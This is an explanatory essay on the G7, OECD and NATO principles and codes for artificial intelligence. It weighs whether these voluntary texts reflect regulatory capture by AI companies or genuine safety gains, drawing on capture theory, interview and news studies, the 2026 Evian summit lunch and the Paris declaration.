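# G7, OECD and NATO commitments on AI: regulatory capture or genuine safety?

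## The G7, OECD and NATO texts and the dispute about them

Since 2019 the Group of Seven (G7), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) have each adopted principles for artificial intelligence (AI). The G7 has also adopted a code of conduct for the organisations that build the most advanced systems. Together the texts cover much of what a safety law might, including testing before release, security, transparency and human oversight, but no court can enforce them. Supporters regard the texts as the quickest way to make AI safer, while critics think they mainly serve the AI industry.

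### Three bodies that cannot legislate for companies

The G7 is an informal group of seven large democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It held its first summit in 1975, after the oil shock, and the European Union has taken part since 1977. The group has no permanent secretariat and no legal status (Banque de France, 2026), or "no legal existence" in the words of the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs (*France's action in the G7*). Each year one member holds the presidency, pays for the work and sets the priorities. Japan held it in 2023, Italy in 2024 and Canada in 2025, and France holds it in 2026. The G7 cannot pass laws or impose fines. It issues statements, and each government decides what, if anything, to do about them.

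The OECD is a treaty organisation of 38 member states, governed by a Council. Most of its work consists of comparing policies and collecting data, but the Council can also create legal duties through Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain. Its Recommendations are not legally binding. The OECD describes them as political commitments that adhering governments should do their best to carry out. For AI, the members chose this weaker form and adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Even a Decision would have bound only states, so AI developers would have had new duties only once their own legislators or regulators had imposed them.

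NATO is a military alliance founded in 1949. Its members agree on how their armed forces work together and, increasingly, on which technologies those forces should adopt. NATO has no authority over what companies sell to civilians. Its members have leverage over defence suppliers as their customers, but the alliance's revised AI strategy proposes only to "encourage" industry to build systems that fit its requirements and principles.

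Lawyers call these texts soft law, meaning rules that states or companies declare they will follow but that no court or regulator can enforce. Binding law means the statutes, regulations and ratified treaties that create legal duties, such as the European Union's AI Act. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to act in a stated way. Breaking the promise carries no legal penalty in itself, but a company that misleads its customers or investors may still break some other law.

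### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD Council adopted its Recommendation, usually called the OECD AI Principles, on 22 May 2019. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. The Council revised the definition of an AI system in November 2023 so that it plainly covered generative AI, and made broader changes to the text in May 2024. By then 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

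The definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. This is wide enough to include both a bank's credit-scoring model and the largest chatbot.

The first half of the text sets out five principles. AI should benefit people and the planet. Those who build and run it should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy and fairness, and should make sure humans can oversee it. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone harmed by its output should get enough information to challenge it. Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives. Finally, developers and operators should be accountable for how their systems work, which means keeping records of data and decisions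 and managing risk at every phase. The 2024 revision added a safety provision more concrete than the rest, under which people should, where appropriate, be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

The second half makes five recommendations to governments: to fund research, build up the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, adopt policies that let AI systems move from the laboratory into use, prepare workers for the change, and cooperate internationally, including on technical standards. Much of this promotes AI rather than controlling it. Only the third recommendation deals directly with regulation. In it, the OECD advises governments to use flexible, outcome-based rules, provide controlled environments for experiments, and review their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". The text does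 not propose a licence, a regulator or a penalty.

The OECD Recommendation uses qualifying phrases throughout, such as "as appropriate", "where feasible" and "consistent with the state of the art", so an outsider would struggle to prove that any government had failed to follow it. The main check is a report by an OECD committee to the Council, due within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that. The 2024 report concluded that adherents were implementing the text and that it remained relevant. The committee is made up of the governments concerned, so its conclusion may still be correct but is not an outside audit. The OECD also publishes an index of countries' progress.

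### The Hiroshima Process

Japan used its G7 presidency to respond to the spread of generative AI, and leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023. In a statement of 30 October, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the 11 guiding principles the process had produced for organisations developing advanced AI systems, and a code of conduct that expands on them. In December the digital ministers combined these into a wider policy package, which also contains guiding principles for all "AI actors", including those who only deploy or use the systems.

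The code is the more specific document and the one at the centre of the dispute. Its full title is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, "Hiroshima Code of Conduct" for short. It builds on the OECD AI Principles but has a narrower target: developers of the most advanced systems, including foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as chatbots. Universities and public bodies may endorse it as well as companies. Its 11 actions fall roughly into four groups:

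- Finding and reducing risks (actions 1, 2 and 8). Developers should test systems before release and throughout their use, with independent outside testers as well as their own staff. After release they should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, for instance by paying people who report flaws. They should also give priority to research on reducing risks.
- Informing others (actions 3, 4, 5 and 7). Developers should publish a report on the abilities, limits and test results of each significant new release, share information about incidents with other companies and with governments, and disclose how they manage risk. Where the technology allows, they should help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
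- Guarding systems and data (actions 6 and 11). This includes protecting model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model, against outside attackers and against insiders. It also includes checking the quality of training data and safeguarding personal data and intellectual property.
- Wider aims (actions 9 and 10). Developers should apply AI to problems such as climate change, health and education, and contribute to international technical standards.

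The first action is by far the most detailed. The G7 lists dangers there that testers should consider, and the list is fairly bold for a text that seven governments agreed in 2023. Several of the dangers have no counterpart in the OECD AI Principles: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

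Under the code, developers should look for signs that their models could help someone build a biological weapon, but it sets no threshold for how much help would be too much. It also bars developing or deploying systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it doesn't define "substantial" or appoint anyone to judge. The strength of the language varies between provisions. Organisations "commit" to pay attention to the listed dangers, "as appropriate", and they "should" secure their model weights. On copyright, the G7 only encourages them to put suitable safeguards in place.

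Under the code, organisations are to take these actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", so on its face it is a stopgap. The G7 also promised in the code to develop monitoring tools, and in 2024 it asked the OECD for them. The result was the Hiroshima Reporting Framework, a public questionnaire that opened in February 2025 and that the OECD revised in May 2026. Staff check that a participant has answered every question, but they do "not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that 31 organisations had answered the revised version by October 2026.

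NATO's defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021, which contains six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence (NATO, 2021). Allied leaders endorsed a revised strategy in July 2024, and one of its main aims is to get AI into allied forces faster. A review board is responsible for putting the principles into practice, and NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026) describes it as the focal point for responsible use.

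| Text | Date | Addressed to | Legal status | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019, revised 2023 and 2024 | Mainly governments; also everyone who builds or runs AI | Non-binding Recommendation | Periodic committee report to the OECD Council; index of countries' progress |
| Hiroshima guiding principles and Code of Conduct | 2023 | Developers of advanced AI; a further set of principles covers all AI actors | Voluntary guidance | Public questionnaire; no check on the substance of answers |
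| NATO Principles of Responsible Use | 2021, kept in the 2024 strategy | NATO and its members' armed forces | Political agreement among allies | Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board |

### Promises by states and promises by companies

The commitments in these texts differ in who made them and what they cover. Governments that adhere to the OECD AI Principles have made a promise about their own policies. The OECD Council also calls on companies to follow the principles, but companies have not promised to do so. NATO's members have made a promise about their own forces.

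Governments wrote and endorsed the Hiroshima Code, but almost all the work in it falls to developers. The governments undertook little beyond keeping the text up to date and developing ways to monitor it. Companies adopt the code voluntarily. Inflection AI, then a young chatbot developer, did so as soon as the text appeared. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, the company presented the code as an international extension of the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the US government at the White House in July 2023.

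A developer that never endorsed the G7 code and releases a dangerous model without testing it has broken no promise, and neither has any G7 government. If the developer had endorsed the code and reported on its testing, it would have broken its word, but the heaviest sanction in the reporting system is that the OECD may remove its name from a web page. A government that adheres to the OECD AI Principles and then does nothing about AI safety faces at most criticism from its peers.

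### Three positions

Some critics hold that texts like these keep rivals out of the market. Outside testers, insider-threat programmes and transparency reports cost money, and a large developer can spread that cost over far more revenue than a start-up can. Once business customers or public purchasers begin to expect the paperwork, a voluntary code makes it more expensive to enter the market. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which industry influence turns policy against the public interest. Supporters sometimes describe the same effect as a selling point. The OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, for example, presents the view of Salesforce, a large American software company, on reporting under the code. The organisers want small companies to take part, and the OECD (2026) said that it had streamlined the questionnaire particularly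 for small and medium-sized firms.

A second group of critics has the opposite worry, that the texts discourage legislation. A minister who can point to a code backed by famous names has less reason to push for a bill, and a company can tell legislators that the work is already under way. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, comes close to this view. In a 2025 statement reproduced in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, it warned G7 leaders that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights" and urged them to turn the principles into enforceable rules. This says that soft law is not enough, which is a weaker claim than that soft law hinders binding law. CAIDP also called the Hiroshima Process "critical progress" and belongs to its community of supporting organisations.

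Defenders hold that the texts improve safety now and prepare for later legislation. Legislatures are slow, and different countries' laws may conflict, so it helps if governments and developers agree early on what responsible conduct looks like. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, see the 2023 package as a promising sign of international alignment. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, expect published reports to help companies learn from one another and, eventually, to give policymakers a benchmark. They add that public reporting is unlikely to suffice on its own. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* treats the questionnaire and the European Union's existing rules as complementary.

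These positions are less opposed than they seem, because they concern effects on different people: competitors, legislators, and the engineers and managers inside AI companies. They may also fit different texts, or the same text at different times. A complaint about the cost of compliance applies more to the Hiroshima Code, with its testing and security programmes, than to the broad language of the OECD AI Principles. A single code could improve testing in its first year, give a parliament an excuse for delay in its third and supply the wording of a statute in its fifth. The last two effects could also occur at the same time in different countries.

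Events in 2026 have sharpened the disagreement without settling it. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session with G7 leaders at the Evian summit, the first time AI company chiefs had done so, according to the G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto. On 20 October the G7's digital ministers met online to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and the risk that people could lose control of such systems. 春夏冬 reports that they considered what developers could do to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the life of a model, before and after it reaches the market. This closely matches the wording of the first action in the 2023 code. A defender can take the similarity as proof that the code gave governments a lasting common language, while a critic can take it as a sign that the stopgap is still in place three years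 later.

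## What regulatory capture means and how it could be shown

Scholars use "regulatory capture" to describe both a code that shuts out start-ups and a code that prevents legislation, though the two would harm the public in different ways. People often use the term loosely. Companies take part in most AI policymaking and usually benefit from it, so signs that look like capture are easy to find, but showing that capture has happened is much harder.

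### Influence and harm

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers.

Suppose engineers from a large AI company persuade G7 officials to include a provision on protecting model weights from theft. The company has influenced the text, and may gain from it if its own security is already good. But if the provision makes a dangerous model harder to steal, the public gains too, and this is not regulatory capture. Now suppose seven governments write a code without consulting any company, and settle on vague wording because they cannot agree on anything stricter. The code may be useless, but this is an ordinary policy failure rather than capture.

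Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, since regulators need companies' technical knowledge. In a law review article, Reiss (2012) argues that calling a close relationship between industry and regulator "capture" condemns it from the start and hides its possible benefits. This argument has some force for frontier AI, because few companies train the most capable models and officials who refused to talk to them would know little about which tests are practical.

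The public interest is the harder half of the definition. Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but experts also named innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty, among others. A code with light duties that seems sensible to someone who prioritizes innovation may therefore look captured to someone more concerned with safety.

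In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) ask anyone who alleges capture to state an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. They do not try to settle what that interest is. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, that the industry intended the shift, and that it acted on that intention effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing a motive is not enough: in their analogy, a son who quarrelled with his father days before the father's murder is a reasonable suspect, but the quarrel would not convict him.

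Requiring intent makes this test stricter than the two-part definition. Carpenter and Moss accept that researchers using it may miss real cases, because they think false diagnoses are currently far more common. The test is arguably too strict for some kinds of influence. For example, an official who spends years at meetings with AI executives may come to share their assumptions without anyone having planned it. Carpenter and Moss would count this as "cultural capture" only if companies deliberately tried to shape opinion for their own benefit. Wei and colleagues also include cases in which companies take advantage of existing social ties.

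### Established firms that want regulation

The best-known theory of capture concerns companies that want more rules. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but scholars now treat it as the founding statement of the idea.

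Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry with political influence could ask for cash, but then new firms would enter the market and claim a share. He thought this explained why American oil refiners had sought quotas on imported oil instead of a subsidy. Established firms do better if the state keeps rivals out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks that served only one railway station carry 14,000 pounds, but limited trucks that served two or more, and so competed with the railway, to 7,000 pounds.

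The most important version of this theory for AI is capture by entry barriers, in which established firms obtain rules that smaller or newer rivals cannot afford to meet. But Stigler observed that regulation can also favor small firms, which often have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input, against 3.8% for the largest. Entry barriers may do the most harm to firms that do not exist yet and so cannot lobby.

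The theory is hard to apply to soft law, because a start-up can ignore soft law and still sell its model. A voluntary code could keep the start-up out of the market only indirectly, if customers or public purchasers demanded compliance or if legislators copied the code into a statute. A critic who claims that a voluntary code blocks entry therefore has to show that it does so in one of these ways, as well as show the cost of compliance.

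Stigler's method has drawn as much criticism as his conclusion. He held that researchers should infer a regulation's true purpose from who gained and who lost by it. Carpenter and Moss reject this, citing the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They also discuss American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had complied, and presumed that the firms now valued the rules as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing American law or broad public support could equally explain why the rules lasted and met so little opposition.

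Even a rule that keeps small firms out may be worth having. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman observes that rules with net benefits for health or safety can still weaken competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and many smaller American banks closed or merged because of the costs of the 2010 financial reforms. Few people would conclude that drug companies should not have to test their products. Unequal costs are a reason to ask how much safety a rule provides, and whether a less expensive rule would provide as much.

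### Industries that want less regulation

In the opposite case, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Wei and colleagues extend the idea to rules that governments never make. Carpenter and Moss believe that most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has concerned corrosive capture. They point to American banking before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, when two federal agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Banks could also choose their markets or legal form to fall under the least strict regulator. Carpenter and Moss offer these as plausible cases and hold them to the same standard of proof as any other.

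They also give a reason to expect corrosive capture more often. Fewer rules reduce costs for nearly every company in an industry, so companies can easily agree to ask for them. An entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others, which makes a common campaign harder to organise.

Weak oversight might suit an industry better than none. In 1892 the president of an American railroad was considering seeking repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised against it in a letter. He wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would protect the railroads against harsher legislation. Critics who think that AI codes displace law suspect a similar bargain.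 Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss warn against reading too much into it. The letter is evidence of what one interested lawyer expected of the commission, not of how the commission then behaved.

The two kinds of capture call for nearly opposite remedies. If a code shuts out start-ups, governments could relax or drop it. If a code exists to hold off legislation, relaxing it would only reward the companies, and the remedy would be a binding law. A law that exempted small developers might address both complaints, but only if the exemption did not cover dangerous systems.

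Capture is also a matter of degree. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter call capture weak when industry influence makes a rule worse but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Capture is strong when the rule does net harm. They suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

The value of a voluntary code depends on what would have happened without it. A diluted code that gets a few companies to test their models more carefully is better than no rules at all, but it could be a serious loss if a parliament would otherwise have passed a statute. Much of the disagreement about the G7 and OECD texts is about which of these alternatives was realistic.

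### Sincere and self-interested supporters

The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why it is unreliable to judge a rule by its supporters. Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the closures removed their competition. Yandle came to the idea after reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. He had expected industry representatives to welcome his efforts to get rid of costly rules, but some were afraid he would succeed.

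A similar coalition could easily form around AI. A researcher who fears a catastrophe and an executive who wants fewer competitors might both support compulsory outside testing, and one person could hold both motives. Neither motive would determine whether the tests work. To judge the policy, someone would have to find out whether the tests catch dangerous models and how much they cost.

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts who disagreed about why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. One thought some companies could sincerely accept public safety as a priority. A former congressional staffer suspected that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to meet the same standard. Either motive could explain why a company supports a code that describes what it already does.

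People who allege capture can have ulterior motives, though this doesn't show that a particular accusation is false. Wei and colleagues doubt that some accusations in AI policy are sincere, particularly those from companies that would benefit if others believed them. A developer that opposes safety testing has an obvious reason to say that its larger rivals invented the danger to get rid of a competitor. Wei and colleagues also warn that accusations made while a policy is still under debate can be counterproductive, and cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped to justify deregulating the ride-for-hire industry.

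### Evidence from AI policy

Research on capture in AI policy is thin. Wei and colleagues searched for articles that mentioned it and kept 120 of the 255 they found, but many of those gave the subject a paragraph or less. Their own interviews are more informative. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the experts a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which of them mattered most for AI. Wei and colleagues report these as the most common answers:

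| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby or meet policymakers directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold or selectively release what they know | 9 |
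| Status | Policymakers defer to people with prestige or technical standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage, which then influences policymakers or the public | 7 |

Some experts worried that companies' own safety policies, and the voluntary commitments they made at the White House in 2023, in effect set the agenda for later regulation. They thought such announcements also served to persuade policymakers that companies were already being careful. Wei and colleagues add that this need not be harmful and that self-regulation is often beneficial.

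Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on using policy to hold back competitors, and in two of them the expert doubted it was happening. One said AI companies were not trying to protect a market because their products were not yet commercially successful, a reason that is much weaker now. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not believe US AI policy was already captured, although many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

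These are the opinions of a small group that the researchers did not choose at random. The list of mechanisms may also have prompted some of the answers, so the counts are better read as a rough ranking than as measurements. The study covers only the United States, and Wei and colleagues warn that capture in international institutions may take very different forms. At the G7, officials from seven governments have to agree on every text, so a company that influences one government still needs the other six to accept its wording. But if a company gets its preferred wording into an early draft, officials may not want to reopen it. The interviews cannot show which effect is stronger.

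*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of capture in the news. It lists 27 mechanisms in five categories and reports 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Several of these mechanisms bear on voluntary codes. "Ethics washing" means posing as a guardian of safety or ethics without meaningful action. "Standard setting in consortia" means that companies draw up standards in a favourable group and leave out others with a stake in them. The paper also records the arguments that accompanied capture. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation. A less common one was that AI needs rules but that non-binding pledges and codes of conduct are preferable.

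The figure of 249 depends heavily on how the team chose and labelled the articles. Twenty-five came from a collection of articles about capture that experts had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI regulation from three periods around major policy events between 2023 and 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' selection but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Two people labelled each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to reach a joint reading, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team could have reached a rather different total.

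The categories are also broader than the two-part definition. The mechanisms that Birhane and colleagues found most often include disregarding and misinterpreting existing laws, for example in copyright and privacy cases. But breaking a law does not in itself influence the people who make or enforce it. Another mechanism is industry involvement in making policy without a clear legal mandate. Read literally, that could cover company comments on almost any voluntary code, including comments that improved it.

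Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and that their results do not show whether these mechanisms affected regulation. They repeat the second caution in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. They still conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. They may be right, but a count of mechanisms in news reports cannot establish that. The list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for in a particular case.

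### Four questions about a voluntary commitment

Neither study followed a single commitment from its drafting to its effects, which is what a finding of capture would require. For the texts of the G7, the OECD and NATO, and for companies' own pledges, the evidence has to answer four questions:

1. Who shaped the text? Drafts, consultation records and meeting logs can show whether companies supplied wording or got provisions removed. This would establish influence, but not harm.
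2. Did companies change their conduct beyond what they would have done anyway? If a developer already tested its models for help with biological weapons, a promise to keep doing so adds little. Defenders need cases in which a company started a practice, or kept it up under commercial pressure, because of the commitment.
3. Who bears the cost? Capture by entry barriers requires more than a heavier burden on small or new firms. The burden must also buy too little safety to justify it, and the established firms must have helped to bring it about.
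4. What happened to legislation? The case for corrosive capture would be strong if companies used a voluntary commitment to argue against a bill and legislators then dropped, delayed or weakened it for that reason. If legislators instead wrote the commitment into law, that would favour the defenders, unless they would otherwise have passed something stricter.

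## Who writes the commitments

Governments adopted the G7 and OECD texts, but companies helped to prepare several of them. Company staff sat on expert groups, commented on drafts and tested the reporting questionnaire, and in June 2026 their chief executives had lunch with the G7's leaders. Officials need the companies' technical knowledge, so company involvement is weak evidence of capture. Comparing a draft with the final text is more informative, but outsiders can rarely do it, and the clearest case comes from the White House, not the G7 or the OECD.

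### Expert groups, a survey and a pilot

The OECD AI Principles began with an expert group that the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, a body of government delegates, decided to set up in May 2018. According to the OECD's background note to its Recommendation, the group had more than 50 members from governments, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then turned the group's output into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text in March 2019, two months before the Council adopted it.

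Companies therefore took part while the ideas were being developed, but not when governments settled the wording. They also have a permanent channel through Business at OECD, which represents employers' and industry federations. The Trade Union Advisory Committee represents unions, and a separate council represents civil society groups that work on digital policy. The three bodies are formally equal, since all can comment on drafts and none has a vote. However, an industry federation can usually pay for more specialists than a coalition of charities can, though this is a general presumption and not a finding about the talks of 2018 and 2019.

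The group's instructions probably mattered more than its membership. The committee had asked for principles that would foster both trust in AI and its adoption, so the Recommendation's support for AI was part of the brief before any company's expert spoke. Companies may have influenced the delegates who wrote that brief, but showing this would require evidence from before May 2018.

G7 officials worked much faster on the Hiroshima texts. On 13 October 2023, the European Commission opened a week-long public survey on the 11 draft guiding principles. The survey closed ten days before the leaders welcomed the final version. A company with policy staff in Brussels can answer in a week, but a start-up or a small charity may not notice the survey in that time.

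The questionnaire for the Hiroshima Reporting Framework took longer. In 2024, under Italy's G7 presidency, experts from businesses, universities, civil society and research institutes in G7 countries contributed to a first draft, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD then tested the draft from 9 July to 6 September with 20 organisations from ten countries. Five of the countries were G7 members: Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. No organisations from the other two members, France and Italy, took part. The remaining five countries were Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland.

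The pilot's participants included developers of advanced AI, global technology companies, start-ups, research and academic bodies, and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing. Their interests differed, since developers benefit from questions that are easy to answer and compliance firms benefit from questions hard enough that clients will pay for help. The start-ups could have objected to anything only a large company could manage. Testing a questionnaire on the people who will fill it in is also normal good practice. A more reasonable worry is that the people who read the answers had less say than the organisations that give them. Civil society groups contributed to the draft, but the UK government does not list them among the kinds of organisation in the pilot.

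After the pilot, the OECD planned to map other reporting schemes, remove duplication and shorten the questionnaire where it could. These changes might have spared companies pointless work or removed awkward questions. To tell which, someone would have to compare the July 2024 draft with the version that opened in February 2025 and match each deletion to the comments that led to it. By the launch, Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Salesforce and SoftBank had pledged to report in the first round, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Large companies evidently found the final questions acceptable, which could mean that the questionnaire was weak, or that it was good but asked about work they were already doing.

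### The lunch at Evian

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the Evian summit, G7 leaders held a working lunch with AI executives on the theme "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". The Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) listed the expected guests that morning. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of six smaller laboratories: Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from the United Kingdom. The list included at least one company from every G7 country, which suggests that the hosts were thinking about national industries as well as safety.

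The lunch was private, and most of what is publicly known about it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC. Amodei reportedly told the leaders that their countries should cooperate, without China, on "structured access" to frontier models (control over who may use them) and on trade in chips and critical components. He also wanted cooperation against AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

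Accounts differ on who called for an American-led coalition. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) attributes the call to all three companies. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, attributes it only to Amodei and Hassabis, and reports that Altman proposed an international forum on testing. The difference matters because Altman, according to OpenAI's briefing, wanted "globally accepted standards for testing", and it is hard to see how a coalition that excludes China could set them.

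A coalition on Amodei's terms would disadvantage Chinese developers, who compete with all three companies, but it might also make it harder for terrorists to get help with a biological weapon. As with Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, the executives' commercial interest does not settle whether the proposal is good. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly accepted that the United States could take the lead on standards, but Constantin reports that the lunch produced no binding commitments. The lunch is good evidence of the executives' access and of what their companies wanted, but very little evidence that they influenced any text.

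The smaller laboratories were not neutral either. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the company's focus at the summit was on extending its "sovereign AI" partnerships to all G7 countries. Cohere was selling an alternative to governments that were nervous about depending on American firms. The companies are therefore unlikely to have agreed on everything, and a company may object to a rule that would shut it out. But rivalry between companies does not give the public a representative. Associated Press and PYMNTS name executives and heads of government, but no trade unionist, consumer advocate or independent safety researcher.

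Governments also had good reason to be nervous. On the Friday before the summit, Anthropic had disabled its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer after the Trump administration ordered it to block foreign nationals from using them. At the opening dinner on Monday, several delegations discussed a way around the restriction with American officials, mainly the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that the plan would give selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models (*G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, The Jerusalem Post). One source said that the partners could be countries or companies.

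These talks fit poorly with the usual picture of capture, because a government that can make a company withdraw its best products at short notice is not obviously under that company's control. The other G7 governments were in a weaker position. They wanted the models partly to find flaws in their own computer systems, and the European Union was seeking access to Mythos to study the risks it posed. A government that needs Washington and the model's developer to grant it access has a motive to go easy on both when the G7 drafts its next text. There is no direct evidence that any government did so, but this dependence could soften a text without any lobbying.

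### The Paris declaration

Five months later, on 9 November, six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations became the first signatories of a declaration in support of the Paris call for AI safety and security. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Only Canada and France belong to the G7. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The civil society organisations included SaferAI and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation.

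The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) notes that the statement remained open to new endorsements. A missing name therefore may not mean a refusal. Still, the first list looks rather different from the one for the Evian lunch:

| Company at or expected at Evian | Home country | On the first Paris list? | Home government on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
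| OpenAI | United States | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom, with an American parent | No | No |
| Meta | United States | No | No |
| Salesforce | United States | No | No |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | France | Yes | Yes |
| Black Forest Labs | Germany | Yes | No |
| Domyn | Italy | Yes | No |
| Sakana AI | Japan | Yes | No |
| Synthesia | United Kingdom | Yes | No |

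All six of the smaller laboratories signed, four of them without their own governments signing. That would be odd if the largest developers had designed the declaration to burden small ones. The smaller firms may have liked the text, or they may have expected it to require little of them and thought that being listed beside OpenAI would help their reputations.

The wording fits both explanations. Signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities and with independent outside evaluation. This is firmer than the Hiroshima Code, under which developers "should" use outside testing. But the promise is only as demanding as the law or guidance in each country, and where a national authority has set no standards, signatories have none to comply with. They also agree to publish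 the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, and outsiders will be able to check whether they do.

Safety organisations signed the declaration, which is a reason not to dismiss it as a company text, but this does not show that they shaped it. Critics of the industry may sign a weak statement because it is better than none. Companies may also be willing to sign a strong statement because nobody can enforce it.

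### The order Trump shelved and the order he signed

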